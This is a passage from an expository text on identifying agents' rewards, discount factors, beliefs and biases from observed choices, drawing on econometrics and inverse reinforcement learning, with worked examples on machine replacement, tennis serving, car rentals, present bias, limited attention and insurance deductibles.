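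The equation can have several solutions, so this restriction is not enough to identify the discount factor, although many applied researchers believed it was. In one example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the choices exactly. An impatient agent with a lot at stake in the next period can respond as strongly as a patient agent with little at stake. Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition, only finitely many solutions lie below any limit less than 1, so the restriction reduces an interval of possible discount factors to separate values.

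In some problems the list has only one entry, and machine replacement is one of them, because a replacement erases the machine's history. If replacing pays 0 in both states, the original rates of 10% and 50% imply that running a good machine pays $2.20-0.80\beta$ more than running a worn one. An observer who knew that the true difference was 1.47 could conclude that $\beta$ is 0.9. If the observer instead assumed that good and worn machines pay the same, $\beta$ would have to be about 2.7, which is impossible. The observer could therefore reject this exclusion restriction, even though rewards with no restrictions can fit any choices.

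Finding a believable restriction is harder. For Rust's buses, the restriction would be that Harold Zurcher's running costs are equal at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, therefore use assumptions that economists already make about the shape of rewards, such as that a payoff rises with some variable or rises at a decreasing rate. Some of these give equations with at most as many solutions as there are states, and others give inequalities that can remove values from the list. How much an inequality helps depends on the data. In our example, assuming that running a good machine pays at least as much as running a worn one would remove nothing, since this holds for every discount factor below 1.

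Estimating the discount factor is worthwhile because most studies assume a yearly value between 0.9 and 0.99, while Hao and colleagues cite several that estimated it and found values below 0.9. But these methods require knowing the distribution of the shocks. Abbring and Daljord report a result by Norets and Tang that if the distribution can take almost any form, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 is possible again, even with a specific functional form for the reward.

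### Rewards that depend only on the state, and the option to leave

Machine-learning researchers often assume that the reward depends only on the state, which cuts the number of unknowns from $|S||A|$ to $|S|$. Rolland and colleagues point out that one agent is then enough if the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead, which is exactly the condition that makes two discount factors enough when the reward also depends on the action.

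Rawat and Rust describe a method by Justin Fu and colleagues that relies on this assumption. It trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's steps from a learner's, and splits the network's score into a reward and a shaping term, which doesn't affect which behavior is best. If the reward depends only on the state and nothing happens by chance, the reward part equals the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot by disabling two of its legs. Their learned reward allowed the robot to learn a new way of crawling, while a reward learned without this split failed completely.

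The assumption that rewards depend only on the state suits a robot that only has to get somewhere, but it rules out any direct cost of acting. Under it, replacing a machine would have no direct cost to its owner. Keeping a good machine leads to a worn one half as often as keeping a worn machine does, so the log odds of keeping a good machine would have to be half those of keeping a worn one. The observed log odds are 2.20 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one, so the assumption is false here.

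Economists have a more natural restriction when the agent can leave for good. If leaving gives zero reward, both immediately and afterwards, its total value is 0 in every state. Under logit choice, the value of being in a state is then $V(s)=-\log\pi(\text{leave}|s)$, which is lower in states where the agent is more likely to leave.

When few readers give up on a serial story, the next chapter may be good, or readers may expect better ones later. If 5% give up at this point and the rest read the next chapter, reading on has a value of $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.94$, which includes the chapters still to come. If 20% would give up after the next chapter, the chance to continue from there is worth $-\log 0.2=1.61$, or 1.45 today with a discount factor of 0.9, so the next chapter itself must be worth 1.50. If only 5% would give up after it, the later chapters would account for 2.70 of the value and the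 next chapter for only 0.25.

In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) combined this restriction with Fu's method so that rewards could depend on actions. They used 15 months of reading and payment records from a fiction platform. Two groups of readers did most of the reading and made nearly all of the purchases. One group tended to pay for the next episode, and the other waited until it was free. In their simulations, giving a reader free access could increase that reader's later purchases, and longer waits could move reading towards paid episodes.

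Longer waits change how quickly a reader can move from one episode to the next, so this last forecast may depend on assuming that giving up always gives a reward of 0.

### When preferences change with the environment

A second environment helps only if the agent has the same reward function in both. In the 2014 review, Rust doubts that preferences are this stable, and gives the stigma of welfare as an example. Robert Moffitt found in 1983 that only 69% of eligible American families took part in the main welfare programme for families with children, and showed that stigma could explain why the others did not. Economists can model stigma as lowering the utility of claiming and estimate its effect from people's choices, but governments can change it. Rust argues that the Reagan and Clinton administrations used the media to stigmatise claimants while tightening the rules.

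Under Reagan, the government audited recipients of disability benefits on a large scale and ended many people's payments, and new applications fell sharply. Some people may have stopped applying because they expected a refusal, which is a change in transition probabilities. Rust's estimated models cannot explain the whole fall this way without also assuming that stigma increased, which is a change in the reward. An observer who treated the periods before and after the audits as two environments with the same reward function would therefore infer the wrong reward. Kenneth Wolpin, whose book Rust was reviewing, conceded that some of his forecasts, such as the effect of time limits on welfare, are not credible if the new policy carries a different stigma.

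In the machine example, suppose an advertising campaign for the improved machine makes replacing worth 1 more to the owner in either state. The owner now replaces 12.8% of good machines instead of 5.1%. An observer who assumes stable preferences concludes that $c$ is 2.2, when it was 0 before the campaign. An observer who also sees how often the owner replaces worn machines can detect the mistake, because $c=2.2$ implies a replacement rate of 39% and the actual rate is 76%.

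The observer could repair the model by treating the campaign's effect as an unknown. If the discount factor is known and the effect is the same in both states, the four rates determine all the unknowns, but no rate is left to test whether the effect is the same. If the campaign might have changed each reward separately, the new environment would add four unknown rewards but only two replacement rates, and the original rewards would be as uncertain as before.

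## Beliefs: when the agent may be wrong about its environment

Every reward computed so far for the machine's owner assumes that the owner knows how quickly machines wear out. But people act on their own estimates, and a record of their choices does not include those estimates. Suppose again that the owner replaces 10% of good machines and 50% of worn ones, that the discount factor is 0.9 and that replacing pays 0. If the owner believes that a good machine wears out with probability $q$, the reward for keeping one must be

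$$r(\text{good, keep})=2.20+1.45\,q.$$

The inferred reward is 2.92 if the owner knows the true wear rate of 0.5, 2.20 if the owner believes that machines never wear out, and 3.65 if the owner expects every good machine to be worn by the next period. The more the owner expects to lose by keeping a machine, the larger the immediate reward needed to explain why the owner keeps it.

These owners behave identically until the machine or their information about it changes. If the manufacturer makes a machine that never wears out, and both owners know it, the well-informed owner will cut the replacement rate for good machines to 5.1%. The owner who already thought that machines never wore out will go on replacing 10%. If an adviser instead tells this second owner the true wear rate of the old machine, the owner will replace 14% of good machines and only 34% of worn ones, because a new machine is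 worth less than the owner had thought. The same advice would have no effect on the well-informed owner.

### Probability times payoff

The problem already exists in one-off choices. Someone who carries an umbrella may think that rain is likely or may especially dislike getting wet. A 20% chance of losing 10 and a 40% chance of losing 5 have the same expected loss. In general, an agent who maximises expected utility compares actions by $\sum_\omega p(\omega)u(a,\omega)$, where $\omega$ is the unknown state of the world. For any other beliefs $\tilde p$ that give every state a positive probability,

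$$p(\omega)\,u(a,\omega)=\tilde p(\omega)\left[\frac{p(\omega)}{\tilde p(\omega)}\,u(a,\omega)\right],$$

so an agent with beliefs $\tilde p$ and the payoffs in brackets would make exactly the same choices.

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a person whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Those probabilities are unique only if we adopt the convention that an outcome has the same value in every state. The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni studied state-dependent utility, where this convention fails. For example, £1,000 may be worth less to someone who has become seriously ill. A person who refuses to pay much for insurance that pays out on illness may think illness is unlikely, or may expect to have little use for the money when ill. Offering more bets on illness would not separate the two explanations.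 Drèze showed that choices can reveal more when the agent can influence the probabilities, for instance by giving up smoking.

Sequential choices have the same weakness. In the machine example, the agent's beliefs add four unknown probabilities, one for each combination of state and action, to a problem that already had more unknowns than data. The log-probability reward, which makes every state equally valuable, fits the choices whatever the agent's beliefs and discount factor. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the general conclusion that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, even in principle.

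### Assuming beliefs or asking about them

Assuming rational expectations removes all four unknown probabilities, since the observer can estimate them from the data. The assumption is easiest to defend when agents have long experience and quick feedback, as a maintenance manager with a large fleet might. It is harder to defend for one-time decisions, such as when to leave school.

Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that it is difficult to infer preferences and expectations jointly from choices, and Manski and Sheshinski cite the paper for this point. Economists who study the financial return to schooling disagree about its size, so it is odd to assume that teenagers know it. A teenager who leaves school may dislike studying or may underestimate the return. Manski recommended asking people for their expectations as numerical probabilities and using the answers instead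 of assuming what people expect.

If the machine's owner said in a survey that a good machine has a 20% chance of wearing out, the inferred reward for keeping one would be 2.49. If the owner gave only a range of 30% to 60%, the inferred reward would lie between 2.63 and 3.07. Survey answers can be unreliable, since many people round to 50% and the number someone gives an interviewer may not be the one they act on. But researchers can check whether the answers help to predict choices. If they instead assume that everyone knows the true probabilities, they have no stated beliefs to check.

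### When the observer knows the objective

An observer who knows what the agent wants can use choices to study beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that the server wants to win the game. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If the server mixes these directions in equilibrium with the receiver, each must offer the same chance of winning, because otherwise the server would do better to use the best one more often.

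Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, tested this on ten pairings of top players on hard courts, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing. They estimated the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and the chance that the server then wins the point, letting both depend on where the player had recently served. They then used dynamic programming to find the best direction at every score. For all ten pairings, they rejected the hypothesis that servers were already doing as well as they could.

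| Server and receiver | Chance of winning a service game with actual serves | Predicted chance with the best serves |
|---|---|---|
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8% | 87.7% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 91.6% |

Gains this large are possible because a small advantage on each point accumulates over a game. Raising the chance of winning a point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

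Anderson and colleagues also fitted models in which the server optimises given subjective beliefs about how each serve will turn out. The fitted beliefs differ from the measured results and make the actual serves nearly optimal. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem is wrong beliefs rather than an inability to plan. This conclusion is less secure than the evidence of lost games, because a server who knew the odds and chose badly could produce the same record, and in models that assume optimisation such errors show up as wrong beliefs. No single account of planning fits every pairing. The best-fitting model has the server look ahead to the end of the point in four pairings, only to the end of the serve in three, and to the end of the game in one. In the other two, a purely statistical description fits better than any of these models.

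*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) found much better play. Across nearly half a million serves, men's win rates were remarkably close to equilibrium. Anderson and colleagues argue that earlier tests missed differences in win rates between serve directions because they pooled serves with different recent histories. When Anderson and colleagues ignored that history in their own data, they rejected equal win rates in only two pairings. But a more detailed model is also more likely to fit chance patterns. They tested their recommended strategies on 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities, and the gains remained. Those variations were centred on estimates from the same serves, so some of the gain could still come from chance. Receivers would also adapt to a new pattern, and Anderson and colleagues say that the ultimate test would be a field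 experiment.

Such an experiment exists for a car rental company, whose objective is presumably profit. The company charged the same for old and new cars and sold its cars early. Cho and Rust (2008) estimated that replacing cars after about 90,000 miles instead of 45,000 would raise the company's discounted profits by 6% to more than 140%, depending on the type of vehicle. An observer who assumed that the company was optimal, as Rust assumed of Harold Zurcher, would have inferred that older cars were costly to keep, but maintenance costs were flat over the range of mileage in the company's records.

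The company feared that customers would switch to cheaper old cars and that revenue would fall. It had once tried a 20% discount and dropped it because too many people chose the older cars. *The Flat Rental Puzzle* (Cho and Rust, 2010) describes a new trial that the company agreed to, which covered more than 4,500 rentals at four locations over five months. Discounts lowered the average rental price of cars over two years old by 13%. Revenue from those cars quadrupled, which more than made up for a 16% fall in revenue from newer ones.

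This is good evidence that the company was wrong about how its customers would respond, but weaker evidence about the full strategy of keeping cars twice as long. Five months is too short to observe the extra years of a car's life or damage to the company's reputation for quality. If managers cared about that reputation for its own sake, part of what looks like a mistake would reflect their preferences. The company was already earning an average pre-tax return of 50% on its cars, so competition had not forced it to correct the error.

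### What competence reveals about beliefs

An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals much more about its beliefs about the world than one with a single known goal, such as a tennis player. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can reconstruct the transition probabilities from the choices of any agent that is reasonably competent at a wide enough range of goals.

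To apply the method to the machine, the observer asks the owner to keep a good machine on 100 occasions, replacing it whenever it wears out, and to bet on how often it will wear out. With the first action, the owner bets either that the machine will wear out at most $k$ times or that it will wear out more than $k$ times. An owner who knows that the rate is 0.5 will choose "at most $k$" when $k$ is 50 or higher and "more than $k$" when it is lower. By varying $k$, the observer can find where the owner switches bets and infer the wear rate from that value.

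The owner need not choose very well. Suppose we require only that the owner's chance of success on each bet be at least a tenth of the best possible chance. The owner may then choose the worse side when the odds are fairly even, but must still choose "more than $k$" for $k$ up to 42 and "at most $k$" for $k$ from 57. We can then infer the wear rate to within about 0.07. With 10,000 occasions, the same requirement would let us infer it to within about 0.007.

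The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that do not change. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice among such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The observer's estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P$ then satisfies

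$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5 and goals of 101 steps, the bound is 0.07 if the agent is perfect and 0.22 if $\delta$ is 0.9. Goals of 1,001 steps lower the weaker agent's bound to 0.07. The bound is less useful for rare events. With a perfect agent and 101 steps, the bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is 0.0045, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could behave as though the event never happened.

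Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not reveal anything about these probabilities. Their proof for longer goals requires an agent that does not randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, and to environments that the agent sees only in part, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because, in the betting example, an owner who chose each bet by tossing a coin would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about wear.

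In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error in the reconstructed probabilities still fell as the goals got longer, in inverse proportion to the square root of their length. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result for agents that are competent only on average. But some competence is necessary. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent does not meet the standard, an observer can construct a different model of the environment that makes the same policy look competent.

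The theorem concerns the true probabilities because it measures competence by success in the real environment. To study beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same procedure then recovers that model. Both versions show only that the agent's choices contain the information in such a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

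This could let an observer inferring an objective replace the assumption of rational expectations with evidence. If an agent has succeeded at many known goals that depend on the wear rate, the observer has reason to assume that it acts on roughly the right rate when pursuing an unknown goal. But the observer must first be able to set the known goals. That is feasible with an AI system that follows instructions, but nobody can give a household thousands of artificial goals and watch how it pursues each one. Richens and colleagues hope to use the extracted models to check the safety of such AI systems.

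### When the observer does not know what the agent knew

An agent whose beliefs are correct on average may still have information that the observer lacks. For example, an owner who replaces a machine may have heard a strange noise. Economists usually specify what the agent knew, but they can instead ask which objectives fit the choices under at least one assumption about that information.

Suppose that 30 of 100 machines have a hidden fault. Replacing a machine costs 1, keeping a faulty one costs an unknown amount $L$, and keeping a sound one costs nothing. The owners, who all face the same costs, replace 18 of the faulty machines and 14 of the sound ones. They were not fully informed, or they would have replaced no sound machines. Replacing the 32 machines cost 32 and avoided a loss of $18L$, so it was worthwhile only if $18L\ge32$. Replacing the other 68 would have cost 68 and avoided a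 loss of $12L$, so keeping them was worthwhile only if $12L\le68$. Therefore $L$ lies between 1.78 and 5.67.

If either condition failed, some owners could have done better by ignoring whatever they knew and always doing the opposite. If both hold, a warning light that came on for exactly the 32 machines they replaced would explain everything. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris generalised this reasoning in 2016. Let $\gamma(a,\omega)$ be the share of cases in which the agent takes action $a$ and the state is $\omega$. Some information explains the choices of a single agent if and only if

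$$\sum_\omega \gamma(a,\omega)\,[u(a,\omega)-u(a',\omega)]\ge0\quad\text{for all actions } a \text{ and } a'.$$

With several agents who affect one another, the corresponding conditions define a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The identified set contains every objective that satisfies them.

The result depends on knowing which machines were faulty. An observer who knew only that 30 of 100 machines were faulty and that owners replaced 32 could conclude only that $L$ is at least 1.07, because the owners might have replaced every faulty machine. If the owners could also be wrong about how common faults are, $L$ could be anything from 1 upwards.

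*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (De Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) extends this approach to sequences of choices, where information may arrive between one choice and the next. In one example, a firm can invest 1 in a project and then either pull out or invest another 1 to complete it. A completed project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. A firm might start after good news and pull out after bad news, even though this sequence always loses 1 and so looks worse than never starting.

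That explanation cannot cover every firm. A firm that pulls out loses 1, and one that completes the project gains at most 2. If a share $x$ of firms pull out, starting is worthwhile on average only when $2(1-x)\ge x$. So if more than two thirds of firms start and then pull out, no information can make the firms' behaviour rational.

De Oliveira and Lamba prove a general version of this test. They show that a sequence of actions is unjustifiable, whatever information the agent had, if and only if some rule for deviating from it would leave the agent better off in every state and never worse off after other sequences. The rule may depend only on the agent's actions so far. An observer who finds one such rule therefore doesn't need to check each possible pattern of information separately. The proof assumes that the agent's actions do not affect what it learns, so it does not cover an agent that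 accepts a lower payoff to learn more.

The same reasoning can also put limits on preferences, such as how much a firm discounts the future. Suppose a firm can adopt one of two technologies now or wait a period. The right technology pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, and waiting multiplies either payoff by the discount factor $\beta$. Choosing at random now guarantees an expected payoff of 4, while waiting yields at most $5\beta$, so a firm that waits must have a discount factor of at least 0.8. If 80% of similar firms wait, the lower limit rises to 0.91. The observer needs to know the payoffs but not what any firm had learned.

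### Beliefs about other players

In a game, each player also needs beliefs about what the others will do. Economists usually assume equilibrium, which means these beliefs match the others' actual behaviour. Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan relaxed this assumption in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium* (2020).

Their method needs a variable that affects what a player expects from a rival but doesn't directly affect the player's own profit. For a retail chain deciding where to open stores, this can be where its rival had stores last year. Those stores affect the rival's cost of operating in a market this year, and so its likely behaviour, but they affect the chain's own profit only through what the rival does now. If the chain's beliefs are correct, its responses to this variable must be consistent with the rival's actual responses.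 This gives a test of equilibrium beliefs that doesn't assume a particular form for profits.

If the test fails, the observer can still recover the beliefs and the relevant features of profits by assuming that beliefs are correct at two values of the variable. Aguirregabiria and Magesan assumed that chains correctly predict rivals in markets near the rivals' existing stores, and left beliefs about more distant markets free. They found significant evidence of biased beliefs, and found that assuming correct beliefs in every market made competition appear much less harmful to profits than it was. A chain may open a store in a market because it wrongly expects its rival to stay out. An observer who assumes that the chain expected the rival to enter will conclude that competition does little harm to the chain's profits.

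## Agents with a specified bias: present bias, limited attention and costly information

A chain that misjudges its rival still makes the best choice given its beliefs. People also abandon their plans, overlook some of their options, and decide without checking available facts. An observer can account for one of these habits by replacing the assumption of optimality with a specific model of that habit and inferring the objective from that model. This model adds unknowns, such as the strength of the bias, so the observer needs more data or more assumptions.

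### Present bias

People who prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Richard Thaler gave this example in 1981. A constant discount factor cannot explain the reversal, because delaying both options by a year would multiply their values by the same number and leave their order unchanged.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting explains the reversal with one extra number. The agent values a stream of payoffs at

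$$r_0+\kappa\,\big[\beta r_1+\beta^2r_2+\beta^3r_3+\cdots\big],$$

where $\kappa$, the present-bias factor, is above 0 and at most 1. (Economists usually write $\beta$ for this factor and $\delta$ for the discount factor.) The agent discounts by $\kappa\beta$ between today and tomorrow, but only by $\beta$ between any two later neighbouring days. If two apples are twice as good as one, the choices above require $\kappa\beta$ to be below a half and $\beta$ to be above it. Psychologists often use hyperbolic discounting instead, which gives a payoff $t$ periods away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ and produces similar reversals.

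An agent who discounts in either way may not carry out its own plans, so the observer also needs to know what the agent expects its later self to do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a payoff of $-1$ now, exercising has a payoff of $-16$ next period, and the benefit of exercising is worth $30$ a period after that. If a payoff $t$ periods away is weighted by $1/(1+t)$, then before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth $-1-8+10=1$. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16+15=-1$, so they would rather go home.

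A naive person does not foresee this change, so they join and never exercise. A sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't join. Someone resolute enough to stick to the original plan would join and exercise. All three have the same rewards and discounting. An observer who assumed optimality would probably conclude that the sophisticated person did not value exercise, although that person would gladly have paid for a plan they could not abandon. Economists also study partially naive people, who expect to be biased in the future but underestimate how much.

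### Telling present bias from impatience

Suppose the machine's owner is sophisticated, with $\kappa=0.7$ and $\beta=0.9$. The owner again replaces 10% of good machines and 50% of worn ones, and the reward for replacing is 0. The rewards that fit these choices are 2.71 for keeping a good machine and 1.03 for keeping a worn one. For an owner with no present bias and a discount factor of 0.63, the product of 0.7 and 0.9, the rewards are 2.70 and 1.01. Both models fit the choices exactly, and the inferred rewards are so close that outside knowledge of the true rewards would hardly help to tell the two owners apart.

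If the biased owner could decide a period ahead how to respond to whatever came up, they would choose to replace a worn machine 61% of the time, but when the period arrives they replace it only 50% of the time. The impatient owner's plan would match what they later do.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that Magnac and Thesmar's result also holds for sophisticated agents, so any values of $\kappa$ and $\beta$ can fit the choices. The observer needs further restrictions, and economists have mostly used the exclusion restrictions that also help to identify an ordinary discount factor.

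Hanming Fang and Yang Wang used such exclusion restrictions to study why many women do not have mammograms. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, they extended Hotz and Miller's two-step method to agents who may be present-biased and naive, and found evidence of both present bias and naivety. They also claimed to prove that enough exclusion restrictions identify all the parameters for almost all data sets the model could generate.

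*A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) explains why that proof fails. "Almost all" allowed for exceptions that take up no volume in the space of conceivable data. But when a model has more equations than unknowns, the data sets it can generate usually take up no volume either, so the claim exempts every case it was meant to cover. In one of the paper's examples, three observed numbers each equal $a_1+a_2$. This gives three equations in two unknowns, yet no data could separate $a_1$ from $a_2$. The correction leaves Fang and Wang's estimates without a proof that the data could determine them, but it does not show that the estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues think that the model may well be identified.

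Their own argument is easiest to follow with three periods. In the second period, only the third remains, so the agent weighs the future by $\kappa\beta$, and an exclusion restriction identifies that product. Further restrictions in the second period would identify only the same product. In the first period, the agent weighs the third period by $\kappa\beta^2$, so a restriction in the first period identifies $\beta$ as well.

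With more periods, the two restrictions give a pair of polynomial equations in $\kappa$ and $\beta$, which may have several solutions. In a problem without a final date, the number of solutions is at most the square of the number of states, unless it is infinite. A problem with ten states could therefore have up to 100 solutions.

Even when there is only one solution, real data may not be enough to find it. Abbring and colleagues report from simulations that the product $\kappa\beta$ is easy to estimate but the separate factors are not, because the two play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. They found the same problem in data on margarine purchases, where they assumed that a rival brand's price does not affect the utility of buying this one. The rival's price may still affect the choice, because shoppers become loyal to the brand they last bought and today's prices help predict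 future ones. This restriction gave them 3,400 usable pairs of states. The published version omits the estimates because the data are proprietary. An earlier study of the same data, which assumed no present bias, estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. At that rate, a payoff four weeks away counts for less than 3% of its value today.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, instead uses changes in choices over time, and proves that they point identify both discount factors and the rewards for a sophisticated agent with a finite horizon. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, allow for several types of people in one population. Their conditions identify the preferences of time-consistent and sophisticated people exactly, but only narrow those of naive and partly sophisticated people to a set of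 possible values. They applied the method to a programme that provided insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Orissa, India, and found that a little over two thirds of the sample were time-inconsistent. Both the naive and the sophisticated people in this group were considerably present-biased.

Abbring and colleagues conclude that economists should look for preference reversals more directly, as experimenters do. For example, someone who pays to lock up their savings, with no immediate benefit, shows that they expect to want the money too soon. As far as Abbring and colleagues know, nobody has yet formally used this evidence to identify a dynamic discrete choice model. Economists would still need assumptions about rewards, since a person's choice between fewer apples sooner and more apples a day later might reverse because they expect to like apples more in a year and a day.

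### What the agent would choose without the bias

An adviser who knows that someone is present-biased may want to recommend what that person would do with consistent discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour does not generally provide enough information for this, even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts. Like the tolls that left an optimal agent's choices unchanged, some changes to the reward leave a naive or sophisticated agent's choices unchanged, though no simple formula gives them. These changes can still alter what would be best under a constant discount factor.

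The theorem covers environments that always end after a limited number of steps and in which the agent can influence at least one state. In any such environment, for every reward function there is another that implies the same biased behaviour but a different optimal policy. The only exception is when the agent's weight on next period's payoffs equals the constant discount factor the adviser wants to use.

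The machine never stops running, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the same thing happens. Both rows of the table exactly fit the sophisticated owner with $\kappa=0.7$. The last two columns show what an owner with the same rewards and $\kappa=1$ would do.

| Replacing a worn machine pays | Keeping a good machine pays | Keeping a worn machine pays | Good machines replaced without the bias | Worn machines replaced without the bias |
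|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.71 | 1.03 | 12% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 2.83 | 6% | 26% |

The actual rates are 10% and 50%. The bias makes the owner replace machines too rarely in the first row and too often in the second. An adviser who knew the bias precisely would still not know whether to recommend replacing machines more often or less often.

This problem also arises without present bias. Skalse and Abate's theorem holds for any two ways of discounting, including two constant discount factors, so an observer of a perfectly consistent agent generally cannot work out what a more patient agent with the same tastes would do. The problem matters more when the agent is biased, because the observer then often wants to know how the agent would act if it discounted differently.

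Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer rewards, beliefs and bias together by assigning prior probabilities to many possible agents and updating them on observed actions. In one example, a person walks towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the doughnut chain was closer to the start, so stopping there was inefficient whether the person preferred the café or the doughnuts. The behaviour makes sense for a naive person who prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut shop when it is near. A second person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop, as a sophisticated person might.

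When someone chose the doughnut shop on two outings and the café on one, a model without present bias inferred that they preferred doughnuts. A model that allowed for present bias gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% agreed that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support for the second model, because the figure is compatible with an even split and onlookers' opinions do not show what the person wants. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and rises if the prior makes random behaviour less likely.

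Evans and colleagues found that when onlookers did not know what the walker knew, both the model and the human judges usually rated a simple preference or a false belief as more likely than temptation. For example, the walker who took the detour might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

### Options the agent never considered

The diner who ordered fish from a menu of fish, beef, pasta and soup may not have noticed the pasta, in which case an observer can't tell from the order whether they prefer fish to pasta. Economists call the options a person actually compares the "consideration set". If this set can be any set that includes the chosen option, every choice is consistent with every preference, so the observer must assume some limit on how the consideration set varies.

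Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed one restriction in 2012. If the person does not consider an option, taking it off the menu leaves the rest of the consideration set unchanged. Write $\Gamma(A)$ for the options that a person considers from menu $A$. The condition is

$$y\notin\Gamma(A)\ \Rightarrow\ \Gamma(A)=\Gamma(A\setminus\{y\}).$$

Suppose a person chooses $x$ from a menu, and removing $y$ changes the choice. They must have considered $y$, or its removal would have made no difference. They chose $x$ over it, so they prefer $x$ to $y$. All revealed preferences in this model come from such changes, or from chains of them.

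*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) gives an example with three options, which we can treat as dishes. A diner picks fish over beef, beef over pasta and pasta over fish, and picks fish when all three are available. No ranking explains these choices under full attention. Under limited attention, we can infer that the diner prefers fish to beef, because removing the beef from the full menu changes the choice from fish to pasta. Removing the pasta doesn't change the choice. Of the six possible rankings, the three that put fish above beef all fit these choices.

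Under this model, an observer learns nothing about the preferences of someone who chooses consistently. If a diner's choices follow one ranking on every menu, removing a dish they did not choose never changes their choice, so they may have noticed only the dish they ordered each time. If the observer could assume that the diner noticed every dish, the same choices would reveal the whole ranking.

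A different restriction on attention implies different preferences. Juan Sebastián Lleras and colleagues assumed in 2017 that large menus overwhelm people, so anything a person notices on a large menu they will also notice on a smaller menu that includes it. The diner who chose fish from the full menu must then have noticed it when only fish and pasta were available. Since they chose pasta from the smaller menu, they prefer pasta to fish, but their choices no longer show whether they prefer fish to beef. The observer therefore has to know how attention works to infer the diner's preferences from these choices.

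For insurance, Levon Barseghyan, Maura Coughlin, Francesca Molinari and Joshua Teitelbaum made a weaker assumption in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021), that each household considers only at least some minimum number of options. Which ones it considers may depend on its preferences in any way. If there are $n$ options and the household picks the best of the $m$ or more it considers, at least $m-1$ options are worse than its choice, so its choice must be among its $n-m+1$ best. Each choice therefore rules out some preferences.

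Suppose a driver has a 5% chance of making a claim each year and can choose a deductible, the part of a claim that the driver pays, of $500, $250 or $100. Each step down adds $30 to the premium. Moving from $500 to $250 saves the driver only $12.50 a year on claims, on average, so a driver who pays $30 for it seems to dislike risk. We can measure that risk aversion by the most the driver would stake on a fair coin toss, however large the prize, with a lower stake meaning more risk aversion. The table uses expected utility with a standard utility function in which risk aversion does not depend on wealth.

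| Deductible chosen | Largest stake if the driver considered all three | Largest stake if the driver considered at least two |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $277 or more | $182 or more |
| $250 | $80 to $277 | Any amount |
| $100 | $80 or less | $182 or less |

Suppose a driver considers deductibles of $100, $250 and $500 and chooses $100. A driver that cautious would also refuse to stake $81 on a coin toss for a prize of a million dollars, and few people would. If the driver considered only two of the three options, the same choice fits a much more ordinary attitude to risk. A choice of $250 would then fit any attitude to risk, because $250 is never the worst of the three. A very cautious driver might have chosen it after overlooking the $100 deductible, and one who hardly minds risk might have overlooked the $500 one.

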